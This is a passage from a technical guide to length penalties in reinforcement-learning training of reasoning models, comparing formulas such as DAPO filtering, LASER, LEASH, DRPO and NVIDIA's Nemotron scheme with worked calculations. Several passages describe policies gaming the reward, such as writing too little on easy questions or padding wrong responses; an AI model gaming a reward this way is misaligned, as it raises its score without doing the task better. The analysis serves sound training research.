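Designers who set a length limit also have to decide whether to penalise the responses it cuts off or filter them out. *DAPO* favours overlong filtering, to avoid punishing sound reasoning for its length. Adding this filter to plain GRPO raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested filtering at four successive limits while training a 7B model on mathematics. At 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses, filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it hurt:

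| Test, after training at a 32,000-token limit | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The AIME differences are small. The researchers put the standard deviation of one AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. But the unfiltered model scored higher on all four tests, and it stayed ahead when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers attribute its lead to the penalty on truncated responses, which they say taught it to write more concisely.

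Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found the opposite at short limits. They trained a 14B mathematics model that can run Python code, limiting responses to 8,000 tokens and later 12,000. Filtering did not help and increased the share of responses that ran past the limit. Many of the overlong responses contained repetition, and the researchers suspect this persisted because nothing penalized it. They went back to treating truncated responses as failures. After that, the truncated share sometimes rose above 10% but soon fell again.

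The two studies reached different conclusions at the same limit of 8,000 tokens, so the limit alone doesn't determine whether to penalize truncated responses. The starting models may explain the difference. AceReason's had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so the limit probably cut off many sound responses. rStar2-Agent's began with responses of about 1,000 tokens, so a response that reached 8,000 was more likely to have gone wrong. This explanation is an inference, but it's easy to check by letting the policy continue a few hundred truncated responses to twice the limit and counting how many finish correctly. If many do, it makes sense to filter truncated responses or raise the limit, but if most of them loop, it makes sense to keep the penalty.

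Filtering out truncated responses also keeps a hard limit from working as a length term. If a team relies on truncation to shorten responses, as in DLER, it has to count the truncated ones as failures.

The effect of filtering also depends on how it is implemented. *DAPO* describes it as masking the loss of truncated responses. If the code does only that, the low rewards of those responses still count in the group average. In a group with four correct and four truncated responses, the correct ones then get an advantage of +1. If the code also drops the truncated responses from the average, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

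### Rewards relative to the group

A fixed limit doesn't adjust for how long a response each problem needs. Group-relative terms need no target length because they compare each response's length with those of other responses to the same prompt.

Kimi k1.5, a model from Moonshot AI, used the shortest and longest responses in the group as the ends of a scale. As *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* gives the formula, λ is 1 and

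S = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min), for a correct response

S = the same value or 0, whichever is lower, for a wrong response

The shortest correct response can gain 0.5 and the longest can lose 0.5. A wrong response never gains from being short but can lose up to 0.5 for being long. Only its position on the scale counts, so a group ranging from 3,000 to 3,050 tokens gets the same spread of rewards as one ranging from 3,000 to 9,000. The LASER authors did not train a model with Kimi's term. They tested group-relative rewards through the version by Arora and Zanette, which scales the correctness reward:

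reward for a correct response = 1 − α × sigmoid((L − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation cover only the group's correct responses. The sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, so a correct response can lose at most α. A wrong response gets no length term.

In the LASER comparison, this reward and the hard limit hurt accuracy on different problems. With α at 0.2, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.1% on the easier MATH500 but only from 28.9% to 28.1% on AIME. Early in training, accuracy dropped while the total reward rose, and the paper concludes that the model was exploiting the length term by writing too little on simple questions.

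Lowering α didn't fix this. Average length was 2,629 tokens at α = 0.4, 3,085 at 0.2, 3,402 at 0.1 and 2,798 at 0.05. The likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, as in the earlier four-response example with the wrong response removed, the division cancels α, so a weight of 0.05 penalizes length as strongly as one of 0.4. Easy prompts produce most of these groups, which fits the loss on MATH500. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not dividing at all, lets α control the strength of the penalty again.

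### Why most later designs penalise only correct responses

If the length term covers wrong responses, the policy could learn to give up early over many prompts it cannot yet solve. Suppose the group contained only the three wrong responses from the example. Under Kimi's formula, the two shorter ones would score 0 and the longest −0.5, for advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training would reinforce two wrong responses because they were shorter than the third. If the term applied only to correct responses, the three rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect.

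The restriction also makes it easy to score every correct response above every wrong one, because the largest possible penalty only has to be smaller than the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer. If the penalty applies to every response and its weight is too high, a long correct response can score below a short wrong one.

Some designs treat wrong responses in the opposite way and encourage them to be longer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposed a reward that follows half a cosine wave:

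reward = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

The values r_start and r_end are the rewards at zero tokens and at the maximum length, with one pair for correct responses and another for wrong ones. The reward falls with length for correct responses and rises with length for wrong ones, so a long wrong response is penalized less than a short one. This is meant to encourage the policy to keep working on problems it hasn't solved, but a policy that is making no progress can get the same benefit by padding its response.

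Li and colleagues compared linear, concave and cosine length rewards within DRPO, which applies length rewards only to correct responses. The linear form gave the widest range of trade-offs between accuracy and length, while the other two tended to give higher accuracy and longer responses. This supports using the cosine form to apply mild length pressure, but the comparison did not test how it treats wrong responses.

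The LASER-DE variant also scores wrong responses more leniently when they exceed the target. Its results were close to those of LASER-D, which gives wrong responses no length term. With the lowest target set at 4,096 tokens, LASER-DE averaged 59.5% accuracy with 3,577 tokens, against 60.3% with 3,520 for LASER-D. These results give little sign that encouraging long wrong responses helps.

Exempting wrong responses from the length term also has a drawback, because nothing in the reward then discourages long ones. GRPO's per-response average also penalizes each token less in a long wrong response, so the corrected loss from the previous section matters more with this design. The exemption requires a clear line between correct and wrong, which a rubric score doesn't provide, so graded rewards need a separate rule.

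### Budgets in the prompt and fixed targets

L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, states a token budget in the prompt and trains the policy to follow it. Users can then choose the length for each request. Its exact version subtracts α|L − budget| from the reward of every response, correct or wrong. In the maximum version, wrong responses earn 0 and correct ones earn

a value between 0 and 1 that falls as L rises relative to the budget: α(budget − L) + δ, clipped to that range

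The constant δ is the reward for a correct response that uses exactly its budget. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* prints the difference as L minus the budget instead of the budget minus L. This is presumably a typo, because it would give longer responses a higher reward.

Below the budget, the reward keeps rising as responses get shorter until it reaches the cap, so the policy may use far fewer tokens than it is allowed. In the LASER comparison, a budget of 4,096 tokens produced responses averaging 1,245 tokens, and accuracy fell 5.5 points below the starting model's. The LASER paper also found training unstable with a 16,384-token window, where each part of the budget range comes up only rarely.

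L1 looks much better in the LEASH evaluation, where it loses 1.1 points of accuracy and uses 81.6% fewer tokens. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues report in *DRPO* that the released L1-Max model was trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The LEASH table compares L1 with the plain distilled model, so L1's result includes accuracy gained in that earlier training.

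LASER uses a step reward instead of a budget in the prompt. A correct response earns a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length, and a wrong one earns no bonus. The maximum generation length is much higher than the target, for example 16,384 tokens with a target of 4,096, so few responses get cut off. A correct response that exceeds the target still earns the full correctness reward, whereas a hard limit at the target would score it as a failure. In the comparison above, LASER kept the starting model's accuracy on MATH500 and gained 2.1 points on AIME.

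LASER-D sets separate length targets for easy, medium and hard prompts, classified by how many responses in the group are correct. Every 20 steps or so, it tests the policy on about 500 problems and picks the shortest target that should allow at least one complete, correct response per group. For groups of eight, it sets the expected number of correct responses at six for easy prompts, three for medium ones and one for hard ones. The target must therefore be long enough for a sixth of the responses to easy prompts, a third of those to medium prompts and all of those to hard prompts. This makes hard prompts almost exempt from the length term. The monitoring increased compute by 3.5%.

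DLER has a similar extension that tightens the hard length limit for prompts the model already solves reliably. It shortened responses by a further 15% on the 1.5B model and 11% on the 7B model. This is one of the better-supported refinements, because two independent designs gained from stricter length control on easy prompts.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Every penalty so far needs a weight, and a weight that suits the start of training may be wrong later. Li and colleagues designed LEASH so that the user sets a target length and the training finds the weight. They treat the problem as maximising correctness subject to a limit on average length. For target T, each response receives

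reward = r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1), clipped to the range from −1 to 1

where r is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. After each step, the software updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × average of (L/T − 1), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

If responses average 1.5 times the target, a step size of 0.005 raises λ by 0.0025 per training step. If they average less than the target, λ falls and the penalty weakens. A response earns no extra reward for being shorter than the target.

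Clipping also has the useful effect that LEASH in practice penalises only correct responses for length. A wrong response already scores −1, so the length term can't lower its reward further. A correct response can also fall to −1, but even with λ at its maximum of 1, it would have to be three times the target length.

The researchers compared the adjusting weight with a fixed one. The table shows changes from the starting model, averaged over four competition sets:

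| Model and target | Fixed weight: accuracy, length | Adjusting weight: accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | −1.6 points, −57.8% | +0.8 points, −62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 12,000 | −2.1 points, −18.4% | −1.0 points, −26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 8,000 | −5.7 points, −38.3% | −5.5 points, −38.4% |

The adjusting weight was better in the first two settings and made almost no difference in the third, where no weight could bring the newer model near the 8,000-token target without a large loss. The *LEASH* abstract gives a 60% reduction on both models, but that figure is right only for the 1.5B model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the claim in the version published at the ACL conference.

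The difference between the two models also matters for interpreting the early-2025 results, many of which come from the same small distilled models. Those models wrote very long responses, which could be cut by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's responses had less room for cuts. A team working with a newer model should expect smaller reductions than the early papers report.

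On the competition sets, average lengths stayed above the targets in all three settings. With a target of 4,000 tokens, for example, the average was 5,873. The constraint applies to the training prompts, and harder test problems can take more tokens. LEASH also sets the same target for easy and hard problems.

### Correct responses with a negative advantage

Li and colleagues object to the way GRPO combines correctness and length, whatever the formula. In their example, a length penalty lowers the rewards of the three correct responses to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones stay at 0, so the group average is about 0.25. The response that scores 0.20, which is 4,000 tokens long, is now below average. Its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17, so training makes its valid reasoning less likely. They call this the root cause of the accuracy losses in earlier work.

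The arithmetic is right, but the example uses an unusually strong penalty. Its rewards come from Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 1, while the DRPO experiments tried α values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the long correct response keeps an advantage of +0.86. With eight responses per prompt, as in those experiments, an α of up to 0.2 can make a correct response's advantage negative only when all eight are correct. Shortening does the least harm on those prompts, although the LASER results on MATH500 show that it can still do some.

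Other formulas more readily make a correct response's advantage negative. With LASER's rewards, a correct response that misses the length target scores below average if the rest of its group is six correct responses within the target and one wrong one. A hard limit gives every truncated response a below-average reward whenever another response in the group succeeds. Yet LASER and DLER report some of the best results for their model sizes, so negative advantages can't fully explain lost accuracy.

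The remedy in DRPO is to compare correct responses only with each other. Each gets a weight

w = exp(s/t) / (average of exp(s/t) over the correct responses), with s = 1 − L / L_max

The setting t controls how strongly length affects the weights. With L_max at 8,000, the three correct responses get weights of 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73 at t = 0.5, and 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15 at t = 0.1. A long correct response may get a very small weight, but never a negative one. A separate part of the objective lowers the probability of wrong responses, whose reward doesn't depend on their length.

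DRPO changes the reward formula and also replaces GRPO's objective with one from an earlier method called DisCO. That objective uses each response's average log-probability per token, so it has much the same length artefact as GRPO.

The experiments correctly measured compression against the same training without a length reward. On a 7B model, DRPO cut average length from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lost 2.6% of accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lost 7.1%. The starting model averaged 4,119 tokens, so training without a length reward shortened responses by about a quarter.

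The gap was smaller on an 8B model, where DRPO scored 0.297 and Arora and Zanette's penalty scored 0.251. The score is the relative reduction in length minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. The researchers limited responses to 8,000 tokens in both training and testing, so the results don't show how well DRPO works on problems that need longer responses.

### Which form suits which case

A LASER-style bonus is a reasonable default for a first run on problems with checkable answers. It doesn't change the reward for wrong responses, never scores a correct response as a failure, and has a target length that is easy to set from the pilot run. With any formula, the truncation limit should be high enough that few sound responses reach it, unless truncation is the length term. The optimiser also should not divide advantages by each group's standard deviation.

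| Form | Correct response | Wrong response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit (ThinkPrune, DLER) | Full reward up to the limit, then scored as wrong | No change | A fixed computing budget, with DLER's training fixes in place | Losses on hard problems |
| DAPO's soft overlong punishment | Loses up to 1 close to the limit | Loses up to 1 close to the limit | Long reasoning that should rarely reach the limit | Does nothing about waste below the threshold |
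| Kimi k1.5 | Gains or loses up to 0.5 by position in the group | Loses up to 0.5 | Prompts with no obvious target length and few all-wrong groups | Rewards short failures on unsolved prompts |
| Arora and Zanette | Loses up to α by relative length | No length term | Prompts of very mixed difficulty | Too little reasoning on easy prompts, whatever α is, under GRPO |
| Cosine reward | Falls with length | Rises with length | Policies that give up too early | Filler in wrong responses |
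| L1 | Depends on the stated budget | Penalised only in the exact version | Products where users choose the length | Responses far below the budget, unstable training with long windows |
| LASER, LASER-D | Bonus for meeting the target | No length term | A first run with a known target, or separate targets by difficulty | No pressure to shorten responses already within the target |
| LEASH | Loses reward above the target, by a weight that adjusts | No further loss | A required average length | Large accuracy losses if the target is too low |
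| DRPO | Smaller but always positive weight | Pushed down regardless of length | Strong compression where accuracy matters most | Needs a different training objective |

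## Calculate the length at which the combined reward is highest

After choosing the form of the length penalty, the designer has to set its strength. If the designer knows from a pilot run how fast each reward rises with length, they can calculate the length at which the combined reward is highest. Training may end at a different length, but the calculation explains why a penalty that suits a correctness reward can be far too weak once a rubric reward is added.

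Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, state the condition for correctness alone. They subtract a fixed cost per token from the expected reward, and the result is highest where one more token lowers the error rate by exactly that cost. A rubric adds a second gain. If A(L) is accuracy at length L, q(L) is the rubric score and w is the rubric's weight, then under the penalty kL/8000 from the four-response example the best length satisfies

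A′(L) + w q′(L) = k/8000

where A′ and q′ are the gains from one more token.

### A worked example

The following curves are illustrative and don't come from any model:

A(L) = 0.8(1 − exp(−L/1000))

q(L) = 1 − exp(−L/2000), with w = 0.5

Accuracy rises towards 80%, closing about 63% of the remaining gap with every 1,000 tokens. The rubric score takes 2,000 tokens to close the same share of its remaining gap.

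With correctness alone, one more token gains 0.0008 exp(−L/1000). Setting that equal to k/8000 gives

L = 1000 ln(6.4/k)

With the rubric included, it helps to write x for exp(−L/2000), so that exp(−L/1000) is x². Multiplying the condition by 8,000 turns it into a quadratic:

6.4x² + 2x = k

x = (−2 + √(4 + 25.6k)) / 12.8

L = −2000 ln x

For k = 0.1, x is about 0.0438 and L is about 6,254.

| k | Best length, correctness alone | Accuracy there | Best length with rubric | Accuracy there | Rubric score there |
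|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,159 | 78.8% | 6,254 | 79.8% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 3,466 | 77.5% | 5,059 | 79.5% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2,549 | 73.8% | 3,616 | 77.8% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1,856 | 67.5% | 2,628 | 74.2% | 0.73 |

At k = 0.1, adding the rubric lengthens the best response by about 2,100 tokens and raises accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy has almost levelled off by then, so the rubric and the penalty set the length between them. Ignoring the accuracy term gives

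L ≈ 2000 ln(4w/k)

which comes to 5,991 tokens at k = 0.1, within 5% of the exact answer. Only the ratio of w to k matters here, so doubling both leaves the length unchanged. At k = 1 the shortcut fails badly, giving 1,386 tokens instead of 2,628, because accuracy is still rising at that length.

The condition can also be used to find k for a chosen length, which is probably more useful. A designer who wants responses of about 4,000 tokens can put that length into the left-hand side to get k. In the example, k is 0.12 with correctness alone and 0.39 with the rubric added, so keeping the same length after adding the rubric requires roughly tripling the penalty.

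### What measured curves look like

The exponential shape has some support. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) fitted the same formula to accuracy under different thinking budgets, with a constant of about 1,000 tokens. The formula needed an extra error term because accuracy often fell beyond 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.

A designer can also use a table of measured accuracy instead of the formula. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images, at five token budgets: 61.6% at 1K, 67.7% at 2K, 72.3% at 4K, 75.2% at 8K and 76.0% at 16K. The successive increases add about 6, 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens of budget. The penalty subtracts 12.5 × k points per 1,000 tokens, or 1.25 at k = 0.1, so the combined reward rises from 2K to 4K and falls from 4K to 8K. These budgets are maximums, and many responses stop sooner, so the gain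 per token written is higher.

In the same data, the model scored 68.9% with thinking switched off, higher than with a thinking budget of 1K or 2K. If the penalty counted the whole 4K budget, the net score at k = 0.1 would be about 67.2%, so not thinking at all could score higher. The marginal condition holds at a local peak, so a designer has to compare the reward there with the reward at the ends of the curve.

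Finding the best length requires the marginal gain from additional tokens, which an average gain per token can't provide. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that thinking raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 53.0% to 77.1% using 6,785 extra tokens, or about 281 tokens per percentage point. That average can help decide whether to use thinking at all, but it doesn't show whether the last thousand tokens were worth using.

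The exponential is least trustworthy for very short responses. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, capped how much a model could write and found S-shaped curves, with accuracy staying near zero below the length a solution needs, then rising sharply and levelling off. Under such a curve, a stronger penalty can make the best length drop abruptly to zero instead of shrinking gradually. For example, if accuracy is 0.8L³/(L³ + 2000³), again with invented constants, the best length falls to about 2,520 tokens as k rises towards 1.69, with accuracy at 53%. Above 1.69, the best length is zero because any attempt earns less than an empty response.

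*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar collapse in training, where accuracy dropped sharply once answers became too short for the model to solve the problem. But length caps probably exaggerate the effect, because they cut off solutions that a policy trained to be brief might have finished within the cap.

### When the rubric score rises in a straight line

A straight line has a constant slope, so no intermediate length balances it against a constant penalty per token. If w times the slope exceeds k/8000, the combined reward keeps rising up to the maximum generation length. If it's lower, responses shrink until accuracy starts to fall, and without a correctness reward they would shrink to nothing. The three correct responses in the first section behaved this way.

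Measured scores can rise steeply with length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed responses to the same clinical scenarios, and found that the score rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. With a rubric weight of 0.5, k would have to be about 0.92 to cancel that gain, assuming four characters per token and a score between 0 and 1. A weaker penalty would favour longer answers for as long as the score kept rising at that rate.

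The rubric score can't keep rising linearly with length, because it has a maximum. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, combines a rubric with a length penalty, and results on it suggest where the rise slows. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.0294 per 1,000 characters above 2,000, with an equivalent bonus for shorter answers. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before this adjustment but trails by 57.8 to 59.1 after it.

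*MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent diagnostic system, breaks down its 525 results on this benchmark by length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000 characters, the length penalty exceeded the rubric gain. The short and long answers came from different questions, which may explain part of this pattern.

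The effect of extra length on the score also depends on what the added text contains. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. But a writer model averaging about 520 characters scored no better than one averaging about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). The longer answers scored higher because they met more criteria. A slope measured on useful additions will therefore overstate how much padding raises the score, at least with a careful judge.

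### When the first tokens are free

Many length terms apply no penalty up to a threshold. Below that threshold, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so any reward that still rises with length pushes responses towards the threshold. In the worked example at k = 0.5, the best length is 3,616 tokens when the penalty starts at the first token, and 5,000 when the first 5,000 tokens are exempt.

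Most of that incentive to write more comes from the rubric. At 5,000 tokens, the accuracy reward rises at a rate of about 0.005 per 1,000 tokens, and the rubric reward at about 0.02. Adding a rubric can therefore lead the policy to lengthen its responses up to a threshold that worked well with a correctness reward alone.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) combines a penalty-free allowance of this kind with a reward for the share of required criteria met. In its tool-use run, the first 6,144 reasoning tokens of each turn incur no penalty, and the next 10,240 incur a penalty of up to 0.1. The run subtracts this penalty directly from the advantage, so dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can't rescale it.

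Responses don't always fill the allowance. *PixelThink* (2025), which trains a model to reason about image segmentation, penalised only tokens above a budget, yet reasoning stayed well below it. The paper argues that its accuracy-dominated reward implicitly penalises length that brings no gain. That can't be quite right, because a longer response with the same accuracy and no penalty earns the same reward. Accuracy may instead have levelled off, with nothing pushing length in either direction. The CL-bench run in the first section is harder to explain this way, because it had a rubric reward and its median reasoning still fell to half the free allowance.

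### Easy and hard prompts under one penalty

For an accuracy curve of the form A_max(1 − exp(−L/τ)), where τ is the length constant, the condition with correctness alone gives

best length = τ ln(8000 A_max / (kτ))

accuracy given up = kτ/8000

The second line is worth noticing. The accuracy that a penalty costs is proportional to τ, and hard problems tend to have a large τ. The table applies one penalty to two invented prompts:

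| Prompt | k = 0.2: best length | k = 0.2: accuracy lost | k = 1: best length | k = 1: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: A_max 95%, τ = 500 | 2,165 | 1.25 points | 1,361 | 6.25 points |
| Hard: A_max 50%, τ = 4,000 | 6,438 | 10 points | 0 | 50 points |

At k = 1, the combined reward is highest when the policy gives up on the hard prompt but still answers the easy one fairly well. An average over both would hide this if most prompts were easy.

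Real problems differ about this much. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), accuracy on easy mathematics problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on hard ones kept improving up to about 8,000. A fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

The obvious remedy is to set the limit relative to each problem. Kleinman and colleagues gave a response its correctness reward only if it was shorter than a stated multiple of the average length of correct responses to that problem. They then assumed a lower cost per token for problems that students get more time to solve, down to a twelfth for AIME. The best multiple was similar across three mathematics tests, although the best number of tokens differed greatly. One multiple can therefore serve a mixed set of prompts, provided the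 designer is willing to spend more tokens on hard problems.

But a better training signal doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A single token limit gave no signal on about 52% of the problems, while per-problem limits reduced that to about 1%. In training, however, neither method shortened responses much. An ordinary length penalty cut them by 5.9% and the best per-problem version by 4.5%. The per-problem version was more accurate, at 83.0% against 80.3%, so which one did better depends on how much accuracy matters relative to length.

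### Tests on trained models

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closest to a direct test, though it uses only correctness rewards. The researchers trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems, varying the method and strength of length control between runs. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and capped each at 16K tokens, which fewer than 10% reached at the start.

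All three models were trained with the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which subtracts βL times the share of the group's responses that are correct. The number β sets the overall strength. For responses of the same length, a problem solved in 2 of 16 attempts carries an eighth of the penalty of one solved every time.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy also rose and then levelled off or fell on most of the other combinations of model and test, including two coding benchmarks. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern with an evaluation limit of 64K tokens and in a comparison at equal computing time, so neither truncation nor the amount of training explains it.

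This supports a peak at an intermediate length, but it doesn't fit the worked example well. The example's exponential accuracy curve never falls, so only the penalty makes the total reward fall. Here accuracy itself fell, so a moderate penalty could both save tokens and raise accuracy. The run without a penalty is also a problem for the calculation. A policy rewarded only for correctness should stop lengthening its responses when accuracy peaks, but this one's responses grew to nearly twice that length. The best length may have been greater on the training problems than on AIME, or training may not have found the best length.

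The size of the gap is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each point on the curve is one trained policy, and choosing the best of several settings after testing tends to overstate its accuracy. The pattern also has exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models, from 27.4% to 35.6% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% on Qwen3-4B-Base.

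The best length also depends on how people will use the responses. As responses got longer, the most common answer among the samples for a problem was right more often, even where the average response was no better, and individual responses varied more widely around it. Longer responses may therefore suit a product that takes a vote over many responses better than one that returns a single response.

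NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, has a medium-effort mode that uses about 2.5 times fewer tokens than its regular mode, for roughly a 7% drop in accuracy across ten benchmarks (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The developers introduced the mode in supervised training and refined it in reinforcement learning. About 2.5% of the reinforcement-learning prompts used the mode, and the developers adjusted the rewards for these prompts based on length. The prompts were all in mathematics, science and coding, but the effect carried over to other tasks.

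If the 7% drop is relative, the first 40% of the tokens produced about 93% of the accuracy. On the exponential curve, this would put regular mode at 6.6 times the length constant and medium effort at 2.6 times. In the worked example, moving from regular mode to medium effort takes a penalty about 50 times stronger, because length changes only with the logarithm of k. However, two points can't confirm the curve's shape, and the report doesn't give the formula for the length adjustments or separate their effect from that of the supervised training. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a smaller saving and a larger drop with the same recipe, at 2.2 times fewer tokens and about 9%.

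There is less evidence for rewards that include a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three runs. Response length stayed stable with a rubric reward and a length penalty, grew uncontrollably with the rubric reward but no penalty, and shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO. The directions of these changes are consistent with the condition, but the comparison included only one penalty strength, which isn't enough to locate the length at which the combined reward is highest.

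### Where the calculation fails

The condition assumes that the policy is trained on the reward as written, but GRPO rescales the reward. In a group where every response is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels k, as it cancelled α in Arora and Zanette's penalty. Length then keeps falling until some responses are incorrect, regardless of the length the designer calculated.

An experiment by Kleinman and colleagues may show this cancellation. They told the model that a question was worth between one and five points and divided the length penalty by that number. In the worked example, a penalty five times weaker would lengthen the best response by about 1,600 tokens. In their experiment, the stated points had no effect on length when the penalty was equivalent to k between 0.16 and 0.8. When the penalty was ten times stronger, the points did affect length, but responses stayed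 under 2,000 tokens on every dataset and accuracy fell significantly. They used unmodified GRPO, so the cancellation is a likely reason the points had no effect at the weaker penalties, though they didn't test for it.

Training can also compare only the lengths that the policy already writes. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length*, the distilled 1.5B model's response lengths for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 45% of their average early in training. With that spread, if responses to a prompt average 8,000 tokens, a 2,000-token response is about 1.7 standard deviations below the average, and a group of 16 may not contain one. The policy has to reach that length in steps, and it may never do so if the lengths in between score worse, as short thinking did in the Skywork data.

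The curves also change during training. In Kleinman and colleagues' training, responses got steadily shorter while accuracy rose at effort settings of 70% and above, so the policy was learning to solve the same problems in fewer tokens. If training halved the accuracy constant in the worked example from 1,000 to 500 tokens, the best length at k = 0.2 with correctness alone would fall from 3,466 to 2,079. The rubric curve can shift toward longer responses if the policy learns to produce new kinds of text that earn credit. A value of k calculated from the starting policy is therefore a first setting, and it makes sense to measure the slopes again about every hundred steps.

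## Set separate limits for the reasoning and the answer

The calculation in the previous section used one penalty for the total length of the response. But correctness depends mostly on the reasoning, while the judge usually reads only the answer, so a penalty that suits one part may be far too strong for the other.

The invented curves can be adapted to show this. Suppose accuracy depends only on the number of reasoning tokens, R, and the rubric score only on the number of answer tokens, N:

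A(R) = 0.8(1 − exp(−R/1000))

q(N) = 1 − exp(−N/300), with w = 0.5

When the same penalty, k = 0.2, applies to the reasoning and the answer, the combined reward is highest with 3,466 tokens of reasoning and 1,260 tokens of answer, and accuracy is 77.5%. Shortening the answer to about 600 tokens would require raising k to 1.8, which would also cut the reasoning to 1,266 tokens and accuracy to 57%. With separate penalties of 1.8 on the answer and 0.2 on the reasoning, the answer shrinks to 600 tokens and accuracy stays at 77.5%. The two parts are less independent in real responses, because better reasoning usually improves the answer's rubric score too.

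### Reasoning can grow even if the judge never reads it

In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a model with 31.6 billion parameters (about 3.2 billion active per token), first on tasks with checkable answers and then on chat prompts with a judge. The judge compared two answers at a time without a written rubric, scoring each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and ranking the pair. Responses quickly got longer during the chat training, mostly in the reasoning, although the judge was given only the answers.

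NVIDIA distinguishes this growth in reasoning from reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. It compares the growth to that of DeepSeek-R1, which used more computation to earn higher rewards. The distinction is reasonable because the judge isn't shown the reasoning, so it can't reward padding there.

But some of the extra reasoning may not have been useful, since training also reinforces any repetition that comes before a good answer. NVIDIA notes that chat prompts usually don't need extensive reasoning, and it decided to penalise length in both the reasoning and the answer.

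### NVIDIA's length control, step by step

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the software arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one with the next, which takes 16. Each response therefore gets two helpfulness scores, and their average is its base reward. If two answers tie, the judge's ranking moves their scores apart.

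2. The software converts each response's reasoning length ℓ into a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the shortest reasoning in the group and 0 for the longest:

   w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

3. It subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, so the results sum to zero.

4. It repeats the last two steps for the answer lengths and adds both results to the base reward:

   reward = base reward + 0.5 × centred reasoning weight + 0.5 × centred answer weight

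5. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The response with the shortest answer can earn a second bonus of 0.5 on the same condition.

The table applies these rules to four invented responses:

| Response | Base reward | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Centred reasoning weight | Centred answer weight | Reward before bonus | Final reward |
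|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 5,000 | 800 | −0.66 | −0.50 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| B | 4.0 | 2,000 | 500 | +0.09 | +0.10 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| C | 4.5 | 1,000 | 600 | +0.34 | −0.10 | 4.62 | 5.12 |
| D | 2.5 | 1,500 | 300 | +0.22 | +0.50 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

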